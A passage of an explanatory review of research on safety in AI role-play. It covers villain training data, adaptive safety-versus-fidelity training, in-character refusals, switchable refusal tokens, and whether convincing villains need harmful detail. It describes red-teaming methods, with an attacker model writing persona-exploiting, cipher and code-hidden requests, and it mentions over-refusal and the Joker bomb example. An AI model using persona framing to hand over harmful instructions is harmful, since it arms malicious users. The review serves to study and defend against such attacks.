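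Their training experiment is more informative. They identified 21 villains among the 95 characters in a public collection of role-play dialogues, then trained Llama 3 8B on mixtures with 0% to 50% villain dialogue. As the villains' share grew, the model steadily improved on its characters' knowledge and style and on choosing how a hostile character would behave, but its scores on questions about offensiveness and bias steadily fell. The safety questions were multiple-choice, so they tested how the model judged a conversation, not what it would write in one.

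Tang and colleagues attribute much of the danger to the combination of character and question. A model playing the Joker can discuss the weather safely, but a question close to his crimes makes a harmful reply more likely. They call this *risk coupling* and address it by letting the model change how it balances safety and role-play quality from one question to the next. During training, two scoring models rate each sample reply for these two qualities, and the model learns to write a target for each quality before it replies. The targets can favor a vivid performance when the question is harmless and safety when it is risky. A second step trains the model further on risky exchanges with villains, keeping only the safer replies.

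| Model and training | Role-play average | Playing hostile characters | Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.344 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive method | 0.618 | 0.396 | 0.594 |
| Llama 3 8B, adaptive method with risky examples | 0.633 | 0.376 | 0.649 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.543 | 0.645 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, adaptive method | 0.711 | 0.551 | 0.680 |
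| Mistral Nemo 12B, adaptive method with risky examples | 0.644 | 0.503 | 0.722 |

The adaptive method improved both averages in both models, which suggests that some of the conflict is avoidable. The risky examples made both models safer still but worse at playing hostile characters, and Mistral's overall role-play was worse than with ordinary fine-tuning.

A sample conversation shows how role-play can become less faithful. A user asks the trained model, playing a character who thrives on chaos, about feeling remorse. The character expresses no regret, then claims never to target innocent people for fun. Tang and colleagues present this as the model becoming more careful around a harmful topic. But the user had asked only about the character's feelings, and the claim about sparing innocent people changes the character.

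### What an average can hide

Li and colleagues tested Persona-Invariant Alignment, which trains a model to treat harmful requests the same way with or without a persona. They also measured role-play with CharacterEval, which has three main scores.

| CharacterEval score | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character consistency | 2.833 | 2.823 | 2.692 | 2.632 |
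| Conversational ability | 3.645 | 3.631 | 3.463 | 3.434 |
| Role-playing attractiveness | 3.054 | 3.054 | 2.860 | 2.815 |

Character consistency fell by about 0.4% in Qwen and 2.2% in Llama, small losses for a defence that sharply cut harmful replies. Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that harmless role-play remained comparable.

The result is much weaker evidence about extremists and villains, because an average mostly reflects the most common kind of character. Villains made up only 2.6% of the portrayals in the collection that Yi and colleagues drew on, before they balanced their test. If CharacterEval had the same share and only the villains got worse, Qwen's fall of 0.010 would mean a fall of 0.010 / 0.026 ≈ 0.38 per villain. Llama's fall of 0.060 would mean about 2.3 per villain, which would remove almost all of a villain's score. Nothing suggests that the losses were this concentrated,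 but the average can't rule it out.

There is reason to expect the training to harm the role-play of villains more than that of other characters. It used harmful requests to teach the model to ignore its persona, and a villain's ordinary conversation resembles a harmful request more than a shopkeeper's does. A test with equal numbers of characters at each moral level, run before and after the training, would settle the question with little effort.

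### Portraying real viewpoints

Playing Joffrey Baratheon badly makes the scene worse, but a model that misstates what animal-rights activists believe misinforms the debating student who is preparing to answer them and misrepresents real people who could object.

Value Kaleidoscope tests a basic part of this skill. It pairs about 31,000 situations with relevant values, rights or duties, for 218,000 pairs in all. The model has to classify each value, right or duty as supporting the action, opposing it or doing neither. For example, the right to life and wellbeing presumably supports stealing food to feed orphans, while a duty to respect property would oppose it.

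Zhang and colleagues, who also ran the survey test in which a model answers as a liberal, tried several ways of training models for this task. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers, with no constraints on the reasoning, worked best. It raised accuracy from 62.4% to 81.1% in Llama 3 8B and from 65.5% to 81.3% in Qwen2.5 7B. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 reached 76.5% without extra training. The trained Llama was correct on 89.5% of the pairs where the right answer was "supports" or "opposes", so many of its mistakes came from choosing one of those labels when neither applied.

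Training Llama to steer better only slightly raised the share of its Value Kaleidoscope reasoning that the moderation filter flagged as offensive, to a level close to GPT-4.1's 9.50%. On the survey questions, the filter flagged only 0.15% of the trained model's reasoning. The choice of questions seems to matter more than the training, since moral dilemmas about theft and killing are bound to mention violence.

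Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the reasoning led to the answer. They showed the reasoning to another model without naming the perspective and asked which answer it supported. On the survey questions, that model's answer matched the original 70.3% of the time after training, down from 79.1%. The researchers read 20 of the mismatched cases from Value Kaleidoscope, and in all 20 the reasoning considered more than one side. A model that considers other views before it answers may well understand the issue better, but the same hedging in the activist's speech would weaken the portrayal.

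Both tests are multiple-choice, so they measure only whether a model knows which side a value or group is on. A model could correctly choose "opposes" for the activist's view of animal testing and still write a speech that activists would not recognise as their own view.

None of these studies compares a real group's views with a model's account of them before and after safety training, so they can't show whether that training softens the account. The nearest evidence comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which found that models playing historical figures voiced the false beliefs of the period but often retracted them when challenged, while still speaking in character. A model playing a medieval astronomer might say that the sun circles the earth, then retract this at the first objection. After light training on a persona, models defended such beliefs only 14%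 of the time. Deeper character training raised this to 62% in Llama 3.3 70B and 42% in Qwen 3 8B.

A real astronomer of the period would have argued back, so the retraction was unfaithful to the character. But the retracted claims were factual errors, so a habit of accuracy could explain the retraction as well as safety training could. The deeper training also made Llama deny modern truths much more often, and the model's internal signals suggested that it had begun to treat some of the old beliefs as true. A developer who wants characters to defend their beliefs when challenged may therefore have to accept some risk that the model itself will come to treat false beliefs as true.

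The design of the OLMo experiment could be used to test how well models represent real people's views. Researchers could have versions of a model from before and after preference training write statements on behalf of a group, then ask members of the group which statements they would sign. Unpopular groups would be the most informative to test, because Jun and colleagues found the largest losses for characters with unusual morality and goals.

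### Refusing in character

If a stock refusal would spoil the portrayal, a model might instead refuse as the character would. *Stay in Character, Stay Safe* (Liao, Wan and colleagues, January 2026) presents a way to encourage this without changing the model's weights, so it works on commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. (A different team, whose first author is also named Liao, wrote *CompanionSafe*.)

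One language model, the attacker, writes requests that exploit a particular character's background, and another, the defender, replies as that character. A judge checks each reply for safety and fidelity to the character. When a reply fails on either count, the system adds to a written library of general safety rules, advice on how each character would decline, and sample replies that passed. The defender receives the relevant entries with each new request. When an attack fails, the attacker revises its notes and tries something else. The score to maximise is safety multiplied by fidelity, so a refusal that breaks character and an in-character reply that gives harmful instructions both score low. OpenAI's reward for safe completions multiplies safety and helpfulness for the same reason.

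In one example, a user asks for an undetectable poison. The musketeer D'Artagnan answers that poison is a coward's weapon and that he settles disputes with steel. Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, mocks the user for wanting something so tame. Neither gives a recipe, and both stay in character better than the unaided model, which cites its guidelines.

Both models improved substantially on RoleBench, which tests how well a model follows instructions in a role and reproduces the character's knowledge. GPT-5.2 rose from 23.4 to 35.6 and Kimi K2 from 24.6 to 35.4. They also refused more of the disguised harmful requests, with the share rising from 79.6% to 84.0% for GPT-5.2 and from 62.5% to 78.3% for Kimi K2. The sample replies improved fidelity most. Without them, Kimi K2 scored 26.5 on RoleBench, barely better than with no library. Without the written rules, which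 cover general safety and how each character would decline, it scored 29.4, so the rules also improved the portrayal.

These results have important gaps. Liao and colleagues tested ten roles, including Stephen Hawking and Deadpool, and did not report villains separately. Their safety score counts refusals whether or not they were in character, so only the examples show the model refusing while staying in character. They list a persona-based attack among their tests, but the main results cover only requests hidden in ciphers and computer code. After 1,000 rounds on each side, the defender still refused only 76% of requests from its own attacker, compared with 62% for the unaided model.

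An in-character refusal is more believable for some characters than others. A proud villain can refuse out of contempt, and a fugitive out of caution. A character who is eager to teach burglars has no obvious reason to refuse, but can still be interrupted, change the subject or demand payment first.

### Adjustable safety controls

A villain suited to a horror game for adults may not suit a homework helper for children, so a single fixed policy will be too strict for one or too loose for the other. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (2024) addresses this with written safety settings that an operator can change without retraining the model. Its test includes settings for game development and book publishing, with 40 prompts each. The game development setting, for example, allows a dialogue in which one character threatens another with a weapon. Other prompts ask for things that a setting forbids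 or allows only in part, so a model can't do well by allowing everything.

*MOSAIC* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, March 2026) replaces written settings with switches. Each switch is a few artificial tokens that the system places before the user's message. These tokens are lists of numbers rather than words, and the researchers tuned them until adding them made the model refuse one category of request. The model's own weights stay the same. To limit over-refusal, the training also penalises any change in the model's answers to requests outside the active categories.

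Peng and colleagues trained switches for addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, using requests that ordinary models answer but that may not suit children. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B with one and with four active categories.

| Method | Target requests refused, one category | Target requests refused, four categories | Other requests refused, one category | Other requests refused, four categories |
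|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules in the prompt | 76.7% | 44.5% | 10.2% | 13.9% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 99.4% | 98.9% | 7.3% | 6.1% |
| MOSAIC, five tokens per category | 99.8% | 100.0% | 4.3% | 1.8% |

Written rules became less reliable as more were added, but the switches did not, provided they were trained to work together. When the researchers trained the switches separately and then combined them, one tended to override the others, and the refusal rate fell to about 50% with two categories and 33% with three.

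Peng and colleagues did not test personas, and their switches would be crude tools for role-play. A switch for horror makes the model refuse the whole subject, including harmless ghost stories, and its fixed refusal message would break character every time. The switches only add restrictions to a model that already answers these requests, so they can't make a villain convincing again if earlier training has made the character bland. They may be most useful for letting a developer apply strict rules to a child's account without also applying them to a novelist's.

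A switch could in principle control operational content without affecting opinions, as the content rule requires. This would require training examples in which the switch is on and the activist gives a fierce speech but refuses in character to explain the lock.

### Whether a faithful portrayal needs harmful detail

Some people who write with models argue that a model can't play a villain both safely and convincingly, because an expert who turns vague about his own expertise doesn't sound like an expert. In an example from Tang and colleagues, the Joker explains how to make a bomb as part of a game's plot. They accept that his answer advances the story but call it a serious safety risk. On this view, a model that withholds the method portrays the Joker inaccurately, and a developer who blocks the method should at least acknowledge that loss of accuracy.

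The opposing argument is that bomb instructions add nothing to a character, because they are the same whoever gives them. A reader learns about the Joker from his pleasure in the explosion. Few readers could tell a real method from an invented one, so a writer who wants technical colour can make up something plausible. In Yi and colleagues' test, the heaviest penalties were likewise for deceit, hypocrisy and selfishness, which don't depend on technical knowledge.

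Jun and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for this side. Their text-generation method strengthens the parts of a profile that a model tends to suppress, by comparing the model's predictions with and without the immoral parts. Fidelity to immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 in Qwen3-8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 in Mistral Small. The share of these characters' lines that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe roughly doubled, from 0.30% to 0.69% in Qwen and from 0.22% to 0.50% in Mistral, but more than 99% of lines still passed. A model can evidently portray immoral characters much more faithfully while producing few lines that a safety classifier flags.

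In that test, models talked only to one another, and no user tried to extract harmful details. Jun and colleagues warn that a malicious user could exploit a more convincing villain, and that judging one line at a time misses persuasion that builds over a long conversation. The result suggests that a model rarely needs harmful details to play a villain well, but it doesn't show that the model would withhold them from a user who asked.

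The case for withholding is weaker when the harm lies in the words themselves. A bank that trains its staff to recognise fraud needs a fraudster whose patter would work on a real customer, and a novelist writing about a cult needs a recruiter whose appeal readers can feel. But a convincing fraudster also produces a script that a criminal could reuse. A developer can't remove that harm without weakening the portrayal, and can only limit who gets the script or how closely it fits a particular victim.
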